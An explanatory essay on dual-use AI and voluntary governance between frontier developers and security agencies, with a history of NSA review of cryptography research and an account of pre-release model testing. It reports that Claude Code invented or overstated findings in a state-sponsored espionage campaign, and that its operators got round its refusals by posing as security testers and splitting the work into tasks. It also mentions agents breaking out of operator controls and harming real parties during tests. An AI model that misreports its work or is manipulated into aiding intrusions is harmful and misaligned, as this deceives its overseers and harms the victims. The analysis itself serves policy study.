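# Dual-use AI capabilities and national security agencies in voluntary governance

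## Dual-use AI, security agencies and soft law

Knowledge or a capability is dual-use when it serves both protective or civilian ends and harmful or military ones. The term is established in export law, where it covers goods such as machine tools, chemicals and encryption software that both ordinary industry and weapons programmes buy. Artificial intelligence has added a case that fits this older law badly. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, can read computer code and find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone do what the software's owner did not permit. The owner can use this ability to repair the flaws, but an intruder can also use it to break in.

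Developers, the companies that train frontier models, are the first to learn what a new model can do. Security agencies, the government bodies responsible for intelligence, defence and cyber defence, hold secret knowledge about weapons and adversaries, and some want to use the new capabilities themselves. As of October 2026, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law requiring government permission to release a frontier model. Developers and agencies have therefore dealt with each other largely by agreement, though governments can still draw on older legal powers.

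### One request, two uses

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws may come from a company testing its own product or from someone preparing a break-in. Most of the team works at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. The paper grades variants of the request by how much of an attack the answer would perform. A scan for syntax errors helps an attacker very little if at all, and a scan for security flaws helps a little. If the user also asks for working attack code, the model does the main technical work, and if the user then tells it to find targets and run the code, little remains for a human to do.

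Developers try to block the dangerous end of that scale with safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Asking users their purpose is a poor way to decide which requests to block. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests for identical actions that differed only in the opening words, and three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. An attacker can also split a large job into many small requests, each harmless by itself.

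The paper proposes ignoring a request's stated purpose and judging its technical content on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the task takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. It presents this as an ordering based on expert judgement rather than a measurement, and acknowledges that it still misses attackers who split a job across several requests. The more lasting point is that defensive value builds up across a large population of ordinary users, while the risk comes from a small number of skilled attackers who cause a disproportionate share of the damage. A strict filter therefore slightly hinders many defenders, while a lax one may greatly help a few attackers whom the developer cannot identify.

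A well-documented abuse of this kind is the espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude Code is Anthropic's commercial coding agent, a program in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

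Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators got round this by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to intrusion and the final choice of what to steal. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on openly available security-testing tools, which are also dual-use.

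Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The company produced these figures itself from the use of its own product, so they deserve some caution. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, accept the campaign as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale, but note that developers who need enormous investment often publicise the dangers of their products. They add that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. On that reading, GTG-1002 is much stronger evidence that AI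 lowers attackers' labour costs than that it gives them new ways to break in.

Anthropic addressed why anyone should keep releasing such models. It argued that defenders need the same abilities, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the data from this case. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in making this argument, but the argument fairly describes dual use in practice, because a safeguard that removed the ability altogether would also have removed it from the investigators.

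### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications for American intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it can have reasons both to exploit a software flaw and to have it fixed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators defend their systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises public bodies and companies on cyber defence. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile and holds classified knowledge of how nuclear weapons work.

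Britain and the United States also have government institutes that evaluate AI models but have no power to block them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change the commerce secretary announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, and the abbreviation became CAISSI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that a presidential order had told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

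NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's official remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Its remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and securing American dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore both evaluates the American industry and advocates for it, which may make developers more willing to give it access but may also make unwelcome findings harder to publish.

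### What each side has and lacks

Developers have the models and the engineers who understand them. They are also the first to see misuse, because customers run the models on the developers' systems. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic detected the activity through its own monitoring, then spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts, warning the affected organisations and passing information to the authorities.

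The case also shows the limits of what a company can do. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not what it did with other companies' models. It could ban accounts, but a company cannot arrest a foreign intelligence officer, impose sanctions or compel another company to hand over its records. A company's staff also cannot easily judge some of the most serious requests. Engineers without a security clearance cannot lawfully learn which details of weapon design are dangerous, so they cannot know exactly what a filter should catch.

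Agencies can supply much of what is missing here. They have threat intelligence, including knowledge of who the few skilled attackers are and what they are after. They also have experts who work on classified subjects, legal powers, and budgets that do not depend on a product making money. They generally lack a frontier model of their own, enough people who know how to test one, and a routine way to see what customers ask commercial models to do. By the time an agency sees an attack from the victim's side, the developer may have had traces of it on file for weeks.

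A developer can give an agency early access to a model and early reports of abuse, and in return the agency can offer warnings, expert testing and a judgement on dangers that outsiders are not allowed to study. Both want to keep hostile states from using or stealing the models, and both would suffer if a model the government had examined contributed to a disaster. These shared interests explain why so much of the cooperation began voluntarily.

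### Where their interests part

Secrecy causes early friction between security agencies and AI developers. An agency may be unable to say why it wants a capability restricted, because the reason could expose a source or a weakness. The developer must then act on a request that it cannot explain to customers, investors or its own researchers. The developer also has secrets about how it builds its models, and may hesitate to share them with officials who talk to its competitors.

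Offensive use creates a deeper conflict between agencies and developers. An intelligence service that spies through a software flaw loses a tool when someone fixes the flaw. A developer whose model has found many flaws will usually want them fixed, if only because it will share the blame for any that an attacker finds next. A defensive agency will side with the developer, while an agency with both offensive and defensive missions has to debate the question internally.

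The executive order of June 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Testers want time, and developers lose revenue while they wait to release a model. Competition makes the delay more costly. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked 2023 Google memo which held that AI companies had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage that would keep a rival from overtaking them. A developer that holds a model back alone may lose the market to a less careful one. If all developers hold back together, each loses less, which is why some firms would prefer a rule that binds every developer to a voluntary agreement that covers only themselves.

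Finally, defence and intelligence bodies buy AI systems, so an official who comes to discuss safety may work for a government that is about to sign or cancel a large contract with the developer. This gives developers a motive to cooperate that has little to do with risk. It also lets the government apply pressure without authority from any AI statute, and a disagreement about permitted uses can become a threat to the developer's business.

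### Soft law and hard law

Soft law is the set of commitments, agreements, guidance and standards that set expectations but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Hard law is binding rules backed by penalties, such as statutes, licences and export controls. Security agencies enforce hard law and also write soft law. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents break through their operators' controls without being instructed to. The practices range from preparation to reporting and include shutting down undesired behaviour and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They also include a structured risk assessment before a training run, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices are voluntary and carry no penalties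 for developers that disregard them.

Export control works through lists and licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technology. An exporter checks the list and considers the item's destination, recipient and intended use to determine whether it needs a licence. If it does, it applies to Commerce, which consults other departments, including Defense, before deciding. Exporting without a required licence can lead to heavy fines or prison.

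US export controls can apply to AI technology that never leaves the country, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Commerce can also act quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for a named export without first amending the general list. Published information mostly falls outside the controls, which makes them awkward to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter.

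Unlike an export licence, which depends on who receives the item, a product licence depends on whether the item is fit for anyone to have. Medicines and aircraft need this kind of licence. The maker submits evidence, and a regulator measures it against a standard, then approves the product, refuses it or attaches conditions. The regulator can usually withdraw its approval later. Licensing AI models this way would require an agreed standard and a regulator with staff able to apply it. In the United States it would also raise a constitutional question, because the courts closely scrutinise any rule that requires permission to publish.

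Speed is the oldest argument for soft law in this field. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, holds that AI develops far too fast for any traditional system of regulation to keep up, and Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* adds that legislation and rulemaking take years. This argument is persuasive against new statutes but less so against existing powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to require licences for two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Governments can act quickly under existing law, though in this case the action was imprecise.

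The technical detail involved is a better argument for voluntary governance. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) introduces a set of European case studies in which governments left rule-making to industry partly because they lacked the expertise to do it themselves. For example, officials could not have dealt with the technology of recycling plastic and paper without help. The methods for testing a frontier model are newer than those for recycling paper, and many of the people who understand them work for the developers.

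Supporters of soft law can also point out that the danger has no settled legal definition. A statute needs a definition that a court can apply. The code-scanning example shows how hard it is to write one, since the same request may be useful or dangerous, and experts can rank such requests only by judgement. A voluntary arrangement can start with a rough definition and revise it after the next test. A licensing law with a bad definition would restrict harmless products or miss harmful ones until the legislature amended it.

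However, AI soft law often lacks enforcement. In a count published in 2021, Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez found 634 AI soft-law programmes dating from 2001 to 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% of them publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that share overstates enforcement, because it includes programmes whose mechanisms are staff training or internal committees as well as those with outside checks.

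The count of 634 programmes is now out of date and contains little about security in particular. Its most frequent theme was education and the displacement of labour. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same research, 79% of the programmes were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle. Only 21 were partnerships, the type closest to an agreement between an agency and a developer, and partnerships may also have working arrangements that they do not publish. The count is best read as a warning about how easily an organisation can announce a programme. *Soft law 2.0* itself warns that programmes without incentives or mechanisms can look like "ethic-washing".

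Self-selected membership is another weakness. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI of September 2026, and a voluntary text binds nobody who stayed away. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. An agreement among the most careful developers can buy defenders some time, but it cannot by itself keep a capability scarce. (Hard law has the same trouble with foreign publishers, so this tells against voluntary rules less than their critics sometimes suppose.)

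The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). When an agreement is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has broken it, which weakens soft law because damage to reputation is one of its few penalties. Some secrecy is still reasonable where the subject is how to break into computers. After the AI agent incidents of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate.

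### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists explain the success of some voluntary rules by the threat of hard law. Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "hierarchy" to mean the legislative and executive decisions by which a government steers. An industry is under the "shadow" of hierarchy when it knows the government could impose such decisions. Companies then restrain themselves to keep the government from acting. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, which set up their own age ratings to avoid government interference.

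The threat is a matter of probability, and much depends on how likely the state is to carry it out and in what form. Héritier and Lehmkuhl do not write this as a formula, but a simple one helps. Let *c* be what restraint costs a company, *h* the harm that a binding rule would do to it, *p* the chance of such a rule if the company does nothing, and *q* the chance if it restrains itself. On these terms alone, restraint pays when

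*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*.

If the threat of legislation is weak, *p* is small and the company carries on as before. If the government intends to legislate whatever the company does, *q* is as large as *p*, and the company again has no reason to hold back. The state therefore needs both a believable threat and a believable promise to leave well-behaved companies alone. When there are many companies, one company's restraint hardly changes the chance of a law, so each is tempted to leave restraint to the others.

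The European evidence supports part of this. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements in the plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation prompted both industries to regulate themselves. The European Commission did little to monitor either agreement strictly or to punish failure. The plastics agreement performed poorly, while market incentives made up for the weak enforcement in the paper industry. A threat of legislation that gets an industry to sign an agreement may therefore be too weak a few years later to make it comply.

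Lehmkuhl's own study of European competition policy in the same collection, however, attributed better results to the Commission's manoeuvres against the member states that were trying to rein it in, and denied that the shadow of hierarchy explained them. The Commission was also divided in the plastics and paper cases, where its environment department would have preferred legislation and its enterprise department liked self-regulation. Companies that see such a split have less reason to fear legislation. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also suggest that the more complex the technology, the less control a government has over those it lets make the rules.

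Most of these conditions look unfavourable for frontier AI. The technology is about as complex as any that a state has tried to supervise. The American government is also divided, since the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Pentagon and the White House want different things from the same few companies. The state does have one advantage, because it deals with several rival developers, and the European studies found that having more than one body to delegate to tends to strengthen the government's position. The comparison is limited, however, because those studies cover only a handful of European sectors, and intelligence services did not want to use products such as PVC for their own purposes.

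Factors other than the threat of binding regulation could also sustain a voluntary arrangement. A developer may cooperate because it needs classified expertise, because it hopes for contracts, because its staff care about the risk, or because a scandal would do it more harm than a delay. Observing how developers respond when the threat changes can help separate its effect from these other motives. If the threat sustains cooperation, developers should show more restraint when officials seek binding powers and less when officials renounce them. If developers keep their commitments as the threat recedes, something else is sustaining their cooperation.

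A threat can also become so strong that complying is no longer really voluntary. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presented the argument that the new executive order, though voluntary on its face, had actually created a compulsory system of approval before release. Conner makes the same charge in a title that uses the phrase "de facto" licensing. Whether the charge is fair depends on whether a developer could refuse the government's request and release its model without suffering any consequences, which the text of the order cannot settle.

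## Voluntary review of cryptography research by the NSA, 1977 to the 1990s

Cryptography, the making of codes, raised the dual-use problem in computing decades before AI did. A code that protects a bank's transfers can protect a foreign army's orders equally well. Until the 1970s, the NSA had the field almost to itself in the United States, writing the government's codes and breaking those of other governments. Academic researchers then entered the field, and the agency eventually had to ask them to submit their work for voluntary review because it had no clear power to require it.

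### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to write to each other in code had always needed to find a safe way to share a secret key first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford and Ralph Merkle of Berkeley proposed a way to avoid this. Each person would publish one key for locking messages and keep a second key, for unlocking them, private. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, announced a workable method in April 1977.

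Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* explains how the encryption works. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with another number, *a*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *a*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. To recover the message, the recipient raises that remainder to a secret power *x*, divides by *n* and takes the new remainder. This works if *a* × *x* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With the small primes 5 and 11, *n* is 55. If *a* is 3, then *x* can be 27. The message 2 is sent as 8, and 8 to the power 27 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can find *x* quickly, but an eavesdropper would have to factor *n*. With primes of fifty digits each, nobody at the time knew a practical way to do that.

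*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), written for the National Academies, reviews the NSA's reasons for worrying about published cryptography research. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or learn from the open literature that their existing codes were weak. Published research might also expose American codes, which stay in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last until 2030.

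Secrecy also harmed security. Businesses were moving money and records over lines that anyone with the right equipment could tap. Landau recalls that the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973 with the help of information from intercepted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. Good civilian codes would have protected those calls.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

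In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on new cryptographic methods. He warned that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under arms-export law, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied any part in the letter, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

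The letter still had some effect. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out copies of his paper. According to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Stanford's lawyers were less sure that the university could pay to defend a student than a professor, so a faculty adviser presented a student's work. The symposium went ahead in October, the government took no action, and Rivest resumed his mailings.

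The government had firmer authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer science professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It gave no reasons or end date and did not tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler, the Phasorphone, which Reason's *Data Privacy* describes as a privacy device for citizens' band and marine radio. After widely reported protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order that October.

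Meanwhile the Justice Department had undercut the legal theory in Meyer's letter. In an internal memorandum of May 1978, it told the president's science adviser that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before publishing their ideas about cryptography. The memorandum did not bind the courts or other departments, but it made a prosecution seem unlikely to succeed.

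### Inman's appeal and the study group

Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In a 1979 speech he said that open publication harmed the agency's work and called for a dialogue with academics. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Most of its nine members were mathematicians and computer scientists, and one was Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel.

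Besides trying to persuade the group, the NSA said it was considering asking Congress for legal powers. According to Pierce, the draft it presented would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without the agency's permission if the work was likely to have a "discernible adverse impact on the national security". The draft did not define the core of information it would protect. This threat of legislation was a shadow of hierarchy, though a faint one after the Justice Department's memorandum.

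The group considered but rejected compulsory review. None of its members had sought a security clearance, so they had seen no secret evidence of harm and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

In early 1981 they recommended a trial, which Landau says was to last two years. The NSA would consult the technical societies about which research areas to cover, then invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. According to Landau, the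 committee's advice would not bind the agency. Authors and journals could decline to take part, and could publish despite the agency's requests.

Davida, who had received a secrecy order himself, sat on the group and dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working codes. He expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one, with the group's own report used as evidence that controls were necessary. He also thought that withholding results would distort the field and that the public had more to gain from good cryptography than the NSA had to lose. He wrote that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

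His fear of compulsion was reasonable in 1981 but did not come true for research papers. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the review was still running and still voluntary.

### Fifteen years of review

The published figures are small and do not quite agree. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. A year later, Landau counted 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. The later count should be higher, so one of them may have included papers that the other left out. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman told the New York Times that the agency approved about 93% of submissions, which would mean it had some difficulty with roughly one paper in fourteen.

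Researchers disagreed about whether to take part. MIT was already sending all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit their papers to the NSA but did not check whether they had, and the American Mathematical Society publicised the agency's requests without endorsing them. An advisory panel to the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage the field.

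Pierce declared the scheme a failure, citing the journalist James Bamford's judgement that its intended participants had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too harsh. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so even 35 submissions in two years would be more than a sixth of the output. A better criticism is that submission was voluntary, so someone with a startling result and a low opinion of the NSA could choose not to submit it, and a count of submissions would not reveal the omission.

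Wallerstein reports that the NSA also feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might appear in print before the agency's reviewers had finished reading it. Authors could submit a paper for publication and to the NSA at the same time, which made the scheme easy for them but didn't guarantee the agency enough time for review.

Grants gave officials another way to influence research. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, though the foundation kept the final decision and would not accept unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that they seek NSA money instead. The NSF funded both researchers, but if a result might need classification, Adleman's award required him to withhold it for up to sixty days during review. MIT objected to similar wording for Rivest and negotiated a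 milder version. Pierce mentions one scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared NSA control of his work. According to the council's 1996 history, which relied on a 1994 report by Landau and others, there was no lasting chilling effect on academic research, though research that people never began would be hard for any such report to detect.

### The Merkle paper

By 1989 Merkle was at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he wrote the paper *A Software Encryption Function*. The government's 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES) was designed to run on special hardware. Merkle designed faster methods for ordinary processors and reported speeds of four to eight megabits per second on a workstation of the day. These methods would have let companies encrypt their data without buying extra equipment.

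*Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports conflicting accounts from those involved. Xerox executives said they had shown Merkle's paper to the government to get an export licence for a program, and that NSA officials had then said they preferred it not be published. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had a copy from one of the people Merkle had asked for comments. *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) passed on a story that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. The company denied any pressure and called it a business decision.

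On 13 July 1989 Gilmore posted the text to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that carried it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide. He also offered printed copies for $10, reasoning that a paper on general sale counted as published and so fell outside the export rules. He had broken no criminal law, and Xerox did not sue. Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with Gilmore's decision, but by then nobody could have recalled the paper.

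If Xerox's account is right, the pressure came through an export application. If Gilmore's is right, it also came through a contract. The study group's promises of an explanation and an appeal were of little use to Merkle because his employer made the final decision on publication.

### Export controls and the Bernstein case

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that the government failed to control research but controlled deployment remarkably well. Both had opposed the agency's policy for years and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports, but their explanation is convincing. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Adding encryption to a finished product was difficult, and selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive and made the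 weakness obvious to foreign customers. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, so export rules held back encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use.

The exportable version was weak. In 1992, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys of DES were about 65,000 times harder to search. Even 40-bit keys had some value against mass surveillance, because an agency sifting millions of messages could not spend a month on each.

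Software was harder to contain than equipment. Philip Zimmermann's email program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) used far longer keys than export rules allowed and spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it.

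Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, took the constitutional question to court. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before publication. The system lacked safeguards such as prompt court review, much as Pierce had argued twelve years earlier. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein had won in practice, but the case set no binding appellate precedent.

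Meanwhile, commercial pressure was building. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that a National Research Council panel called for looser export controls in 1996. Late that year the Clinton administration moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. It also allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Diffie and Landau note that the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too, so exporters expected little to change. The rules of January 2000 loosened controls much further, allowing companies to sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after one technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code once they had notified the government.

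The export rules thus affected far more people than voluntary review did. Review changed a handful of papers and probably did little to slow the spread of knowledge. It built a limited working trust, since many universities and companies kept submitting papers after the threat of legislation had faded. But they gave up almost nothing by cooperating, and the trust never extended to critics such as Davida, who in 1989 was still accusing the NSA of bullying academics.

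### Papers and AI models

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen active researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA understood the subject because it used it every day, and troublesome papers were rare. Frontier AI is similar in the first two respects, at least for hacking, since few companies train the strongest models and the NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers. It differs in how often problems arise. The NSA raised concerns about two papers in several dozen, whereas any new frontier model may be better at attacking software than the last.

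A reviewer can also read a paper from beginning to end, but nobody can learn what an AI model will do by reading its parameters, so model reviewers need time, computing power and access to the running model.

Papers and AI models differ most after release. Anyone can copy a published paper, as Gilmore demonstrated, so a reviewer can stop it only before publication. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can later add safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. The "blockbuster" that worried the NSA is therefore less dangerous in a hosted model, although users would still know about any vulnerabilities they had already found with it. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, as with Merkle's paper, so review can restrain it only before release.

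Delay also harms an AI developer much more than it harmed academic cryptographers, who lost no time because they sent a paper to the NSA and a journal together. A developer that waits for testers loses sales. The easy cooperation of the 1980s is therefore weak evidence that AI developers will accept long reviews without some other inducement.

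## Government testing of unreleased models in the United States and Britain

A government can test an AI model before its public release only if the developer gives it access. Testing institutes in the United States and Britain have had this access since 2024 under voluntary agreements with developers.

### From the White House commitments to CAISI

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release for risks including biological and cyber ones. They kept the choice of tests and testers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, objects that officials and executives negotiated the text without public deliberation.

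Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, added some legally binding requirements. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the trained parameters. This requirement provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers did not need permission to release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

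By then the US AI Safety Institute had obtained access by another route, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that it announced in August 2024. These let it examine the companies' major new models before and after release. The agreements did not depend on the executive order and survived its repeal. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the institute CAISI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI says only that the new terms reflect the secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy.

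CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* links the agreements to alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public because it was so capable at hacking. The White House was also considering a formal government review of new models. Microsoft, however, said it took part because CAISI could add scientific and national security expertise to the company's own testing.

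These dates give a little evidence about why the companies cooperated. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in their agreements between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, even though the federal government had dropped its reporting requirement and showed little interest in a new one. Fear of federal legislation is therefore an unlikely reason. Access to classified expertise, good relations with a large customer and concern about the risks are all more plausible. The threat of regulation may have influenced the three newcomers more, since they signed when a formal review was under discussion, although their negotiations probably began before the review became news.

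British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 without legislation and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its own index of work, UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. The two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. UK AISI also has its own partnerships with developers, and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI.

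The NCSC is UK AISI's main partner among the security agencies. UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC uses the results in its advice to companies. The NCSC has also helped UK AISI design its harder simulations. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work on how defenders could use the same models to strengthen their systems and detect threats.

### How a test works

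A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model at one stage of its training. The checkpoint may differ from the version that customers eventually use. Developers sometimes also supply a later checkpoint, and results can differ considerably between the two.

The developer often reduces or removes the model's safeguards for the test so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the finished product, but they are a better guide to what an attacker could do after stealing the model or finding a way round its safeguards. Such testing is itself risky. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with open internet access and some filters off, during which AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

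The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A harder test uses a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines where the model must complete a sequence of dozens of steps, as a real intruder would. Testers also decide how much computing the model can use, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

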